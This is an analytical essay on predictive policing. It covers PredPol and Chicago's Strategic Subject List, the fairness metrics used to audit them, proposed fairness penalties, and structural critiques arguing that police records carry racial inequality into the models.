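# Race, Police Data and Model Assumptions in Predictive Policing, and What Fairness Audits Miss

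## What predictive policing systems do and what a fairness audit measures

Predictive policing uses statistical analysis to pick out places, times or people for police attention before a crime occurs. It took shape in the United States in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), a review from a think tank that sees promise in the practice, the National Institute of Justice paid seven agencies to develop models in 2009 and funded projects in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011.

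This work produced two kinds of system. A place-based system forecasts where and when crime will be recorded, usually by marking small areas on a map. A person-based system scores or lists individuals by their predicted risk of offending or of being a victim. Both learn from recorded crime, meaning crime that has entered police records, so unrecorded offences are missing from their data.

### A place-based system: PredPol in Los Angeles

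PredPol was the best-known American product of the first kind. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how it ran in trials with the Los Angeles police and the Kent Police in England between 2011 and 2013. Five of the paper's seven authors held stock in the company, and two of the five had co-founded it.

Once an hour, software on the police server sent out the type, address, date and time of each new report of burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle. These offences made up 55 per cent of reported crime in the Los Angeles trial areas. The system divided the territory into squares 150 metres on a side. At four each morning, it re-estimated its model from the past 365 days of reports and ranked the squares by expected crime. The estimate for each square combined its long-run level of crime with a temporary rise after each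 recent incident there. Statisticians call this a self-exciting model, and it was borrowed from the study of earthquake aftershocks. The top twenty squares were marked on a map for each twelve-hour shift. Officers received a printed copy at roll call and were told to "get in the box" when they had time to spare, but they could decide what to do there.

A forecast counted as successful only if a crime of a target type was recorded inside a box during the shift. In the Southwest division, on 117 days when the system's boxes were not used to direct patrols, they contained 46 of 986 crimes, or 4.7 per cent. A human analyst's boxes contained 2.1 per cent on comparable days, and randomly placed boxes would have contained about 1 per cent.

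The model used no names or racial categories. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, lists among the model's inputs both reported incidents, which residents brought to the police, and discovered incidents, which officers found because they were present. A National Academies account of the early tool lists calls for service among its data and excludes arrests. New incidents from the boxes went back into the system. This makes a feedback loop possible, because forecasts direct police, police generate records, and those records shape the next forecasts. The size of the loop can be hard to establish afterwards. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,760 forecasts from the same software under its later name, Geolitica, but the incident reports it compared them with did not show whether an officer on patrol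 or a member of the public had reported each incident.

### A person-based system: Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago police began scoring individuals in 2012. The models were meant to predict who would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within the next 18 months. The fullest official account is the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

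Chicago's Strategic Subject List gave a score from 0 to 500 to everyone the city's police had arrested at least once in the preceding four years, whether or not they had any history of violence. By July 2018 it held 399,412 people. The police department removed the names from its data and sent the rest to researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, who calculated the scores. The department then reattached the names. The fifth version of the model used how often a person had been shot or seriously assaulted, their age at latest arrest (younger people scored higher), their arrests for violence, weapons and narcotics, any gang affiliation, and the trend in their involvement in crime incidents. According to the City of Chicago's public release of the underlying data, *Strategic Subject List*, the attributes exclude race and sex.

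The scores then appeared on a dashboard open to the whole department. The department used them to help select people for a programme that offered social services but also warned them of harsher charges after any later arrest. District commanders could use them as one of ten criteria for an enhanced prosecution scheme. From 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. The inspector general found that the scores had not changed from August 2016 until January 2019, and that some users badly misread them. One district commander estimated that about 95 per cent of the people on the list were gang members or associates, while 16.3 per cent were confirmed members in the department's data. The department shut down the scoring programme on 1 November 2019.

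### The terms of the argument

A data ontology defines what a database can record (offences, people, places, groups), how those things are categorised and which links between them are allowed. Chicago police assigned a permanent number to anyone they had arrested and fingerprinted but not to victims, so someone who had been shot but never arrested could not have a score.

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as a burglary report in a PredPol box. A proxy is a recorded quantity used in place of one that nobody measured. Chicago's models used arrests as a proxy for offences, and a person's arrest counted towards their score even if a court later acquitted them.

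A modelling assumption is something designers decide in advance about how crime or records behave. For example, PredPol's designers adopted near-repeat theory, the theory that one burglary raises the risk of another nearby soon afterwards.

The last two terms come from critics. Racialisation is the process by which people, places or conduct come to be treated as belonging to a race, whether or not the data include a race variable. Critics see Chicago's gang label as an example. Windy City Times reported a university analysis of the list in which 75 per cent of the people with that label were Black and 21 per cent Latino. These percentages alone don't settle whether the critics are right, because there is no independent count of gang members to compare them with. Structural inequality is lasting group disadvantage produced by institutions and past policy, and it can continue without any biased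 individual. If old housing policy confined Black families to a few districts, and police now patrol those districts heavily because more calls come from them, residents there will end up with more police records than people elsewhere for the same conduct, even if every officer is fair.

### Fairness metrics from one table

A fairness audit checks a system for unequal treatment or results. In a standard audit, the auditor computes fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare a model's outputs or errors between groups. For example, suppose a person-based system assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups and flags those it rates as high risk, and the label is a new arrest within two years.

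| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later arrested | 150 | 75 |
| Flagged, not arrested | 150 | 75 |
| Not flagged, later arrested | 50 | 25 |
| Not flagged, not arrested | 650 | 825 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. It is 20 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in group B. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) writes the usual definitions with Y for the label, Ŷ for the model's prediction and S for the group.

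Demographic parity requires a system to flag the same share of each group, so P(Ŷ=1 | S) must be equal for both. Here the system flags 30 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of the other, so it fails. A system that never made a mistake would also fail, because it would flag 200 people in one group and 100 in the other. Some auditors instead use the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable outcomes. Wu and colleagues give 0.8 as a common threshold, below which the data show disparate impact, though a designer can change it. The result depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The ratio of the shares flagged is 0.5, so the system fails, but the ratio of the shares not flagged is 70 to 85, or 0.82, so it passes.

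The false positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 | S, Y=0), is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flagged. It is 150 of 800, or about 19 per cent, in group A and 75 of 900, or about 8 per cent, in group B. Among people who were never rearrested, those in group A were more than twice as likely to have been flagged as those in group B.

The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system missed. It is 50 of 200 in group A and 25 of 100 in group B, which is 25 per cent in each. Researchers use the term "equal opportunity" when groups have equal false negative rates, and "equalised odds" when their false positive rates are equal as well. This system satisfies equal opportunity but not equalised odds.

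Precision is the proportion of flagged people who went on to have the outcome, written P(Y=1 | S, Ŷ=1). It is 50 per cent in both groups, so an officer could read a flag the same way whichever group the person came from.

A risk score is calibrated if, among people given a 30 per cent risk, about 30 per cent turn out to have the outcome. This should hold within each group at every level of score. For a yes-or-no flag, Wu and colleagues define calibration by the formula just given for precision, but equal precision among flagged people doesn't guarantee that the underlying scores are calibrated. Precision can be equal across two groups even if, among people scored at 60 per cent, 70 per cent have the outcome in one group and 50 per cent in the other. Chicago's scores ran from 0 to 500 and were not probabilities, so an auditor could check only whether the same score went with the same rate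 of shootings in each group.

The invented system passes the tests for false negatives and precision but fails those for false positives and demographic parity. Such conflicts arise when base rates differ. Which result should worry people depends on what police do with a flag. Chicago police used flags both for enhanced prosecution, where a false positive was the more serious error, and for offers of social services, where the harm fell on people the system missed who were later shot. A single error rate for "party to violence" combines the errors from both uses.

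### Why maps fit these metrics badly

A person-based system suits this arithmetic because each person is one row in a file, with a flag and eventually an outcome, and an auditor can usually add the person's race. But Chicago's file left out gunshot victims without an arrest, so an audit could not count them as false negatives.

When a system forecasts places, each row is a square of ground during one shift, so it has no race. It also nearly always has no recorded crime. With twenty boxes a shift and two shifts a day, the 46 successes in Southwest Los Angeles come to about one recorded crime for every hundred boxes. By the definition in the table above, about 99 per cent of the flags were false alarms. That is weak evidence against the system, since the practical question was whether a patrol would have done better somewhere else. It is also unclear which people to count as affected by each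 false alarm. A Los Angeles officer took an LAist reporter to one forecast box, and they found an empty lot with horses in it. That false alarm used some patrol time. On a residential block, a false alarm might lead to a dozen stops, and the people stopped might live there or might only be walking through.

Deterrence also makes forecasts harder to score. If a patrol car scares off a burglar, the forecast was right but is recorded as a false alarm. Mohler and colleagues expected this effect and reported that the hit rate in Southwest fell from 4.7 per cent (46 of 986 crimes) to 3.9 per cent (38 of 981) when officers patrolled the boxes. Chance could easily account for the drop, but the scoring problem remains in principle.

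Auditors of maps therefore tend to look instead at who lives in the targeted areas, as *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (The Markup, 2021) does. This measures exposure to forecasts and is close to demographic parity, except that it uses where people live instead of whether they were flagged. Calculating an error rate would require deciding how to divide an incorrect prediction for a box on the map among the people in and around it, and the standard definitions give no rule for that.

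### Use in late 2026

Several early American products are gone. Chicago's list ended in 2019, the Los Angeles police no longer have a contract with PredPol, and CrimeSolutions lists the programme as inactive. Slides published by the National Academies show Geolitica winding down in 2024 and HunchLab, a rival product, passing to the company SoundThinking.

British police forces have continued to use predictive systems. In February 2025, Amnesty International UK counted at least 33 that had used them, 32 for places and 11 for individuals. That count includes past use, but Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance*, a campaign notice from August 2026, still describes local forces as using "crime-predicting" technologies. In June 2026, a national centre for AI in policing opened for England and Wales with £75 million over three years, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Launch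 of PoliceAI* (2026).

The newer American tools flag vehicles and people as suspicious. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Border Patrol programme that scans licence-plate records for unusual driving patterns, and Department of Homeland Security teams that use financial activity to choose people to stop. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026) describes the case of Grace Knowles, who was on a road trip in September 2025 when an officer stopped her, ostensibly for staying too long in the left lane. She says he then told her that a scan of her plate had found suspicious travel patterns, and showed her the map. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that police now use plate readers to find people to suspect, rather than to investigate existing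 suspicions as they once did.

Such tools are even harder to audit with the metrics above. They do flag individual people, but "suspicious" is not an outcome that anyone later records, and police learn nothing about the drivers they let pass. An auditor could count fruitless stops by race but could not calculate the false negative rate.

### The dispute

Defenders of predictive policing accept that bias is a legitimate worry. The R Street Institute recommends confirming that each tool works and adding safeguards. It also notes that the tools first appealed because they might direct police more objectively than tradition or instinct. On this view, a table like the one above is an advance because an officer's hunch leaves no such record.

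Amnesty International UK's *Ban predictive policing* calls instead for prohibition, arguing that data from biased policing produces what it calls automated racism. This objection also applies to the table. The invented system had a false negative rate of 25 per cent in both groups, but every number in that calculation was a count of arrests. If police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, the two rates come from records made in different ways, and the table's four rows would not show this. Defenders can reply that some labels are less exposed to this problem, since a shooting or a burglary reported by a householder depends far less on police discretion than a drug arrest does. The disagreement is over whether metrics computed from police records can show the inequality that critics say shaped those records.

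## The case that bias can be measured and corrected

The people who would repair predictive policing want different things. PredPol's academic founders defended place-based forecasting and studied how to make it fairer. Some quantitative criminologists treat racial disparity as a design problem with a trade-off they can calculate. Jillian Snider, who wrote the R Street Institute review of July 2026, wants police to adopt the tools "with caution" and prefers open models to commercial ones. Alex Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics at the New York City Police Department, would prefer to use AI for police reform first. They all agree that police can use data responsibly if somebody checks the results and acts on them.

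### Where crime and its victims are

Crime clusters in small areas. Mohler, Raje and colleagues write in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (2018) that a few per cent of a city's land may account for 25 to 50 per cent of its crime. Evenly spread patrols would spend most of their time where there is little crime.

Victims are also concentrated, often in poor and minority neighbourhoods. *Predictive policing and algorithmic fairness* (Hung and Yen, 2023) cites Chicago police figures for 2017, when Black men made up about 15 per cent of residents and about 72 per cent of homicide victims. Newspaper reporters had found that 85 per cent of the people with the top score on Chicago's list were Black men. The model counted past shootings as a risk factor, so some of that disparity probably came from who was being shot. Homicide figures are good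 evidence here because police have little discretion over whether to record a killing. They are much weaker evidence about burglary and car theft, the crimes PredPol mainly forecast in its early trials.

The criminologist Andrew Wheeler thinks better data would not remove the disparity. In *New preprint* (2018), he calls the argument over biased crime reports "a bit of a red herring". He mapped twelve years of violent crime in New York in 500-metre squares. Minorities made up about 90 per cent of the people police stopped across the city, and at least 95 per cent in all but one of the twenty squares with the most crime. Wheeler argues that if police replaced crime reports with gunshot sensors, they would still end up in such neighbourhoods, and extra patrols there would mean more stops of minority residents.

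### Choosing the data

PredPol defended its software partly by pointing to the records it used. Brian MacDonald, its chief executive, told The Markup that the company used crimes reported by victims and advised clients to leave out offences that lacked a clear victim and gave officers discretion, such as drug offences. The company also said that excluding race prevented the civil rights violations seen with other predictive models.

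Leaving out drug arrests does remove one obvious way for patrol habits to affect the forecast. But the data feeds still included incidents that officers had discovered, and clients could ignore the advice. The Markup found four agencies using the software to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021. The police chief of one, in Piscataway, New Jersey, did not recall any instruction about crime types.

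In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist and PredPol co-founder, argues that the effect of an officer's bias on crime data depends on whether the officer is dealing with a victim or a suspect. The officer deals with a victim when a resident reports a burglary or the officer notices a broken window, and with a suspect after catching a burglar or finding stolen goods during a stop. An officer biased against Black people would tend to play down a Black victim's loss, perhaps by recording a burglary as vandalism, and to exaggerate a Black suspect's offence. Playing down burglaries removes them from the forecasting data and draws patrols away, while exaggerating offences draws patrols in.

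Police learn of most property crime from the public, so Brantingham expects bias to lead them to downgrade crimes much more often than upgrade them. If so, prejudice would leave Black neighbourhoods with too little protection from burglary. He offers this as a hypothesis and concedes that precise numbers are hard to find.

He also ran a simulation, using a self-exciting model whose true settings he knew to generate artificial crimes, and chose a sequence of 620. He deleted between 2 and 20 per cent of them at random to imitate downgrading, or added the same proportions to imitate upgrading, and re-estimated the model each time. Deletions lowered the estimated background rate of crime and additions raised it. Most of these changes stayed within the normal variation between unbiased runs until downgrading reached about 20 per cent of crimes or upgrading passed 5 per cent.

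This finding offers limited reassurance because random errors tend to cancel out across many locations, while bias against a group would push the estimates for all its neighbourhoods in the same direction. Brantingham himself calls random, uniform bias "not particularly realistic" and says that bias acting on clusters of crimes might give quite different results. Also, if police could misrecord nearly a fifth of burglaries without the estimates looking unusual, an auditor who had only those records could easily miss the problem.

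### Compared with human judgment

Law professor Elizabeth Joh told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) that people should judge data-driven policing against the alternatives. Police have always used wide discretion. An analyst who draws a hot-spot map is making a forecast, and so is an officer who decides which street to drive down. Researchers can rerun software on last year's data with one input changed, but they can't rerun an officer's decisions that way.

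Human judgment is also inconsistent. Hung and Yen cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that algorithms may inherit human bias but avoid the unwanted variation in human decisions, and so could reduce the discrimination this variation causes. Hung and Yen favour careful use of predictive policing, but they think revising an algorithm reduces discrimination only a little. Definitions of fairness conflict, and Hung and Yen want people to decide which one applies through democratic negotiation.

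Software is easier to inspect only if outsiders have access to it. The Markup and Gizmodo obtained PredPol's forecasts because someone had left them on an unsecured server. Only one of the 38 agencies they studied supplied more than a few days of data on when officers had entered the areas PredPol had flagged, and those data were sparse.

Snider favours open methods largely for this reason. Her main example is risk terrain modelling, which maps features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant properties to find places where crime is likely. She wants independent bias audits, published criteria and outside oversight before police start using a tool. She accepts that police data record where officers have looked, and that it is hard to tell what an algorithm adds to "a well-drawn pin map". She values open models mainly because they can show why a place is dangerous and what might be done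 about it.

Nancy La Vigne, then director of the National Institute of Justice, described a project in Newark, New Jersey, to the workshop. According to the National Academies account, risk terrain maps showed gun violence clustering around bodegas. Residents interviewed shop owners and customers, the project installed lighting, and some kinds of violent crime fell. The account gives no comparison area, so it is weak evidence that the lighting reduced crime. But it does show that the harm from a wrong forecast depends on the response, since an unnecessary street light does far less harm than an unnecessary police stop.

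Chohlas-Wood (2026) helped build Patternizr, a New York police tool that links similar crimes. In *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York*, he wants the department to start with AI that diverts suitable emergency calls away from police and reviews body-camera footage, and he does not defend crime forecasting. By 2019, New York officers were recording about two years' worth of video every week, far more than staff could watch. Using AI to review it would make officers' conduct easier to inspect, which would weaken the claim that only an algorithm leaves a usable record.

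Chohlas-Wood also wants rigorous trials before any permanent adoption. A month-long test of gun scanners in the subway found no guns and 12 knives, and produced 118 false alarms. In *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (November 2026), he argues that reforms stall partly because they give busy public servants more information to examine.

### The fairness penalty

The most detailed proposal for repairing a place-based system came from PredPol's own founders. George Mohler and Brantingham were co-founders and board members of the company when they and three colleagues published the 2018 paper. They divided Indianapolis into squares 300 metres on a side and forecast aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft separately. For each square g at time t, the expected rate of crime is:

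λ(g,t) = μ(g) + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ(g) is the square's background rate. The sum covers earlier crimes in that square, which occurred at times tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. Mohler and colleagues calculated μ(g) from the square's past crime and from census counts of the racial groups living there. They included race to control how patrols were distributed across these groups, which a model without racial data could not do in this way.

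To fit such a model in the usual way, a statistician chooses the settings that give the highest log-likelihood:

L = Σ log λ(gᵢ,tᵢ) − Σ ∫ λ(g,t) dt

The first sum runs over recorded crimes and is larger when the model gives high rates to the squares and times where those crimes occurred. The second is the total number of crimes expected across all squares over the whole period. Subtracting it stops the model from scoring well simply by giving every square a high rate.

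Police would patrol the squares with the highest rates. The researchers assumed that each of these squares gets equal patrol, and defined the patrol received by group m as:

pₘ = (average number of group m living in patrolled squares each day) ÷ (number of group m in the city)

If pₘ is 0.02, then 2 per cent of the group live in a patrolled square on an average day. The unfairness measure adds up the squared gaps between every pair of groups:

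F = Σ (pₘ − pₘ′)²

F is zero only when every group receives the same patrol per person. This is demographic parity, applied to where people live. The penalised model then maximises:

L − χF

The weight χ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for equal patrol. The researchers call the model "neutral" when χ is zero, and they set χ at 100 million for the "fair" version. This large weight multiplies tiny squared gaps between groups. If 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another lived in patrolled squares, the squared gap would be 0.0001 and the penalty 10,000.

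F can jump when a square enters or leaves the patrol list, so methods that rely on a smooth slope do not work. The researchers instead used a search that compares trial settings. It finds a local maximum, which may not be the best solution overall.

They fitted both versions to 2012 records and picked fifty squares for each day of 2013. Under the neutral model, Latino residents would have received 200 to 400 per cent as much patrol as white residents, depending on the crime, and Black residents 150 to 250 per cent as much. The Markup's phrase "up to 400 percent more" overstates the Latino figure, which is at most four times the white one. The estimate comes from a research model that used racial data, so it only approximates what PredPol's commercial software would have done in Indianapolis.

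With the penalty, patrol was close to even, but Black and Latino residents still received 20 to 35 per cent more patrol for aggravated assault and burglary because the researchers used the same χ for every crime. The chosen squares shifted towards downtown and mostly white areas in the north and south.

The fair model was much less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with an index that divides the share of crime captured by the share of land patrolled, so random choice scores 1. The neutral model scored 30 to 250 per cent higher than the fair one. Both used the same number of squares, so the fair model captured about 29 to 77 per cent as much recorded crime as the neutral one.

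The fair model still scored from 6 to over 15, and Mohler and colleagues suggest that it might beat human analysts, who scored below 3 in the earlier Los Angeles field trial. That comparison is shaky. PredPol's own forecasts did only about five times better than chance in Southwest Los Angeles, so the high scores in Indianapolis are probably partly due to the city or the set-up.

### How much accuracy to give up

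Wheeler finds a similar trade-off by another method. He limits the expected share of minority residents among the people police stop, and has a computer choose the hot spots with the most crime within that limit. Swapping an area with 30 predicted crimes for one with 28 is a small loss if it greatly reduces the disparity, but swapping it for one with 3 is a large loss. In his New York example, the hot spots chosen under an 80 per cent limit had about 55 per cent as much crime as those chosen without a limit. Even this limit did not achieve parity, because the city's population was about 70 per cent minority.

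He therefore thinks a department could, at best, promise that its forecasts will not make the current disparity worse. Unlike the measure used in Indianapolis, his counts the people police are likely to stop rather than the people who live nearby. The two measures could give very different results in a shopping district.

No formula can determine how much accuracy to give up for fairness. The criminologist Richard Berk notes provable trade-offs between the two. Wheeler, in *Optimal and Fair Spatial Siting*, says that designers can adjust an algorithm to their objectives once they state what they mean by fair, but he also shows that a badly chosen measure can mislead them. Suppose a model's false positive rate is 62 per cent for white people and 60 per cent for Black people. Raising the Black rate to 62 per cent would make the model "more fair" by a measure of equality but would help nobody.

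Corrections can also fail on new data. Wheeler set a separate criminal risk score threshold for each racial group so that about 30 per cent of the people flagged in each would turn out not to reoffend. On cases held back for testing, the figures were 54 per cent for white people and 42 per cent for Black people. An auditor would have to keep checking after the correction.

### PredPol's response

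PredPol did not adopt the penalty. MacDonald told The Markup that the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods that suffer most from crime. He said the company had not given the study to its police clients because it was academic work conducted independently of PredPol. That is a weak reason for not telling the departments that would have to weigh the trade-off, since two of the company's board members co-wrote the study. Robert Cheetham, who created the rival HunchLab, said his firm had responded to a related concern by evening out the number of predictions each neighbourhood received.

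MacDonald's point about protection is more serious. Mohler and colleagues themselves warn that a fairness penalty could draw patrols away from minority victims and let crime rise. Whether that would happen depends on how much patrols protect residents, and on whether the neighbourhoods with the most recorded crime also have the most victims.

An auditor can measure part of the disparity without trusting police records. Calculating F requires only the patrol squares and a census, so any department with a forecast map could publish the ratios. An auditor would need to know how much crime each group suffers to decide whether a ratio of two or four is unjustified, and to measure how much accuracy would be lost by reducing it. Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries, and police record 60 in the first and 40 in the second. Moving a patrol from the first area to the second would appear to reduce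 the crime it covers by a third, when it would actually cover the same amount.

Mohler and colleagues leave open whether the neutral model or the fair model is better. If biased arrests have inflated the crime figures for minority areas, they write, the neutral model's extra accuracy may be artificial and the fair model can remove the bias. If those areas do have more crime, they prefer the neutral model. To choose between the models, reformers have to show that the recording rate, the share of offences that police record, is similar enough across neighbourhoods for an auditor to tell which situation a city is in.

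## The case that police categories carry racial inequality into the models

Structural critics of predictive policing think past injustice helped determine where burglaries happen, as well as which ones the police record. Even if a city's police recorded 60 per cent of burglaries in every neighbourhood, so that its crime map ranked the neighbourhoods correctly, these critics would still object to using the map to direct patrols.

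### Race without a race variable

Pamela Ugwudike, a criminologist at the University of Southampton, has developed this view over several papers. In *Digital prediction technologies in the justice system* (2020), she set out to explain how the risk scores that prison and probation services use in Britain, the United States and elsewhere could produce racially unequal results without a race variable. She rejects what she calls the "bias elimination fallacy", the belief that removing race from a tool removes racial bias. PredPol relied on a similar belief when it said that excluding race prevented civil rights violations.

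Ugwudike traces the problem to designers' choices, including their choice of data, which is usually administrative records such as arrests. If people whom police have stopped before are more likely to be arrested, a learning algorithm will treat a past stop as a sign of risk. Black people face more unwarranted police attention, so they will tend to score higher, and the score will reflect police contact as well as involvement in crime.

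Designers also choose the predictors, which commonly include trouble at school, unemployment and relatives with criminal records. Each can act as a proxy for race. For example, Black pupils in England are more likely than others to be expelled, and a group with more convictions will contain more people with convicted relatives. A House of Commons committee thought it unfair to punish someone more severely because a parent had been in prison.

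Developers also choose the label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict. Police in England and Wales arrest Black and Asian men more often than others, so a tool can accurately predict new arrests and still reveal little about who offends.

Ugwudike calls the result the digital racialisation of risk. The tools overstate the risk that Black people in particular pose, and the scores then reinforce an old stereotype of them as dangerous. She does not accuse designers of intending this, but she objects that a mostly white group of officials and vendors chooses the data, the predictors and even the definition of fairness, while the people being scored have no say.

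Ugwudike explains in theory how a tool could racialise risk but does not measure how often this happens or by how much. She accepts that trouble at school or work is sometimes associated with reoffending, and she cites studies that dispute the evidence of overprediction. Overprediction means a score above the person's true risk, and it is hard to prove from arrest data because nobody has recorded that true risk.

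Ugwudike applies the argument to policing in *Algorithms, policing, and race*. She argues that forecasting systems treat police records as race-neutral proxies for crime, although excessive searches and patrols helped produce those records. The same reasoning applies to a category such as "gang member" if officers use it more readily for one group than another.

### The argument in four premises

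The structural critique can be set out like this:

1. Past policy shaped where people live and how police treat them.
2. Police records register that history.
3. A model treats the record as a fact about a person or a place.
4. The model's output directs further policing.

Critics conclude that the forecasts place new burdens on people harmed by earlier policy and make those burdens look like the result of neutral calculation.

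There is good American evidence for premise 1. In the 1930s, federal maps graded neighbourhoods for mortgage risk and marked many Black districts as hazardous, a practice known as redlining. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025), a philosophy paper, cites a causal study that links the maps to lower home ownership and property values. It also cites studies in which people who grew up in redlined areas were more likely to suffer violence as adults, even after controlling for individual characteristics.

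Premise 2 can mean that police record a larger share of the crime committed in Black neighbourhoods, so the records exaggerate the difference between areas. It can also mean that more crime occurs in those neighbourhoods because segregation and disinvestment concentrated poverty there. Loi and colleagues cite an estimate that violent crime rates in Black neighbourhoods average five times those in white ones. Both could be true, but better data would help only with the exaggeration.

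In support of premise 3, Movva (2021) writes in *Fairness Deconstructed* that researchers treat arrest data as fixed attributes of individuals, although the data also reflect how police treat different groups. An arrest depends on an officer's decision as well as a suspect's conduct, but Chicago's list counted it only towards the suspect's score.

Premise 4 depends on how a department responds to a forecast, since it could install a street light instead of sending a patrol. Ugwudike supports the premise with a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who ran PredPol's algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Drug records suit the critics' case unusually well, and PredPol advised its clients to leave them out.

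A defender can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. If a poor Black district does have more crime, its residents are also the victims, and withholding patrols would neglect people who have already been wronged. Loi and colleagues acknowledge the argument that a larger police presence can benefit minority residents by reducing crime. Critics can't answer it with the four premises alone. They also have to show that patrols give little protection, that the stops and searches harm residents more than the protection helps them, or that something else would protect residents equally well.

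### Evidence that would disappear in a just society

Loi and colleagues try to identify what is wrong with using such records, even accurate ones. They compare two hypothetical systems. The predictive one uses historical crime data to send extra patrols to areas with a lot of past crime. The diagnostic one uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, its software scans footage from nearby cameras for suspects and directs officers to the scene.

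Both systems send police more often to minority neighbourhoods and expose innocent residents there to mistaken stops. Loi and colleagues still expect most people to find the predictive system less fair, and they argue that existing theories can't explain why. Designers could equalise the two systems' false positive rates by requiring stronger evidence before the predictive system sends a patrol, but the unease would remain. Race influences the output of both systems. Both also add new burdens to old ones, which the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls compounding injustice.

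Their own explanation is a counterfactual test. Take a piece of evidence E about an outcome O, such as the location of a crime. E passes if it would still be probative of O in "nearby possible worlds" without the relevant injustice, meaning worlds otherwise as much like ours as possible. Evidence is probative when it changes the probability of the outcome, so one way to write the test is:

P*(O | E) ≠ P*(O)

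Here P* is the probability in the world without the injustice. Suppose an analyst now expects a district to have three times the city's average robbery rate because of its record of past robberies. If robberies would have been evenly spread without segregation, then in that world knowing a street's district would not change the analyst's estimate of robberies there, so the evidence fails the test.

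To apply the test, an analyst identifies the mechanism that connects E to O and decides whether it is part of a structural injustice. If it is, the analyst considers whether E and O would still be connected without it. For the predictive system, Loi and colleagues trace a causal path from redlining through segregation, disinvestment, underfunded schools and scarce jobs to concentrated poverty and crime. Without redlining and segregation the connection would not hold, so the historical data fail the test. The camera passes because optics connect the event to the image. Injustice may explain why the crime happened on that street, but the footage would be equally good evidence of the crime in a fairer city.

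Loi and colleagues also accept some forecasts, such as those that predict pickpocketing at a busy station or respond to a run of break-ins on one block over several nights. A busy station attracts pickpockets because crowds are distracting, and that would be true even in a just society.

That second exception is hard to reconcile with their claim that PredPol draws its power from unjust patterns. By their reasoning, the long-run background rate in PredPol's model would usually fail the test, but the temporary rise after each incident would pass. An auditor with access to the model could report how much each part contributed to each day's map.

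Loi and colleagues argue that we need only reasonable confidence about what a city without segregation would look like. In a just society, for example, eyewitnesses would still be able to describe a fleeing suspect, but a postcode would probably stop predicting whether someone repays a loan. Older tests ask whether a prediction would change if a person's race changed and everything else stayed the same. That is hard even to imagine in a society where race affects people's homes, schools and jobs. Loi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by imagining the removal of a policy such as redlining, which is easier to picture.

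A bigger weakness is that the test treats evidential value as all or nothing, when it comes in degrees. Loi and colleagues hold that historical crime data fail the test because the data's value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies. But as the station example shows, some clustering would remain in any city without those policies, so old records would keep some value. The test needs a threshold for how much evidential value the data can lose before they fail, and Loi and colleagues do not give one.

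### Homicide as a hard case

Homicide records are a useful check on the test because they depend little on police discretion. Loi and colleagues do not discuss them, but their reasoning is easy to apply here. A homicide record passes, like the camera footage, when it is used as evidence that someone died at a particular address. It fails when it is used as evidence that the next killing will be in the same district, because that inference depends on the chain from segregation to concentrated poverty. The records are equally accurate in both uses, so a department could not pass the test by cleaning up its data.

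Retaliation is a harder case. A shooting on Monday may raise the risk of a reprisal by Friday. If people retaliate because people everywhere tend to avenge their friends, the forecast passes, as it does for the run of break-ins. If they retaliate mainly because they distrust the police, and unjust policing caused that distrust, the forecast fails. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about the shootings and still disagree about whether the forecast passes.

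The result also matters to potential victims. In Chicago in 2017, most homicide victims were Black men. If police had to ignore any record that failed the test, the people in most danger would lose protection because injustice had put them in danger.

Loi and colleagues avoid this conclusion by separating punitive from supportive uses. When evidence fails, they call for more caution in punitive uses but see a stronger case for help such as better lighting or mediation of local disputes. On this view, Chicago's use of its scores for enhanced prosecution was suspect, but its use of them to offer social services was, if anything, more justified.

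Patrols are harder to classify as supportive or punitive. Loi and colleagues allow that patrols can count as support when officers are there to help residents, but consider them punitive when officers act as an outside force of surveillance. But the same patrol might deter a shooting and also stop a dozen young men who have done nothing. Whether a homicide forecast is acceptable would then depend largely on how officers behave once they arrive, and examining the data could not settle that in advance.

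### Audit or abolish

Critics who agree on what causes the bias may still disagree about how to fix it. *Predictive Algorithms in Justice Systems and the Limits of Tech-Reformism* (Ugwudike, 2022) criticises attempts to fix it by adjusting the software alone. One of its examples is a 2020 study in which Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp compared ways of debiasing a risk assessment tool. They got the most even error rates, with little loss of accuracy, by keeping the variables that correlate with race and managing their effect. Ugwudike objects that such corrections can leave the label, the outcome the tool is trained to predict, unchanged. If the label is an arrest, the corrected tool may still be learning from biased arrests.

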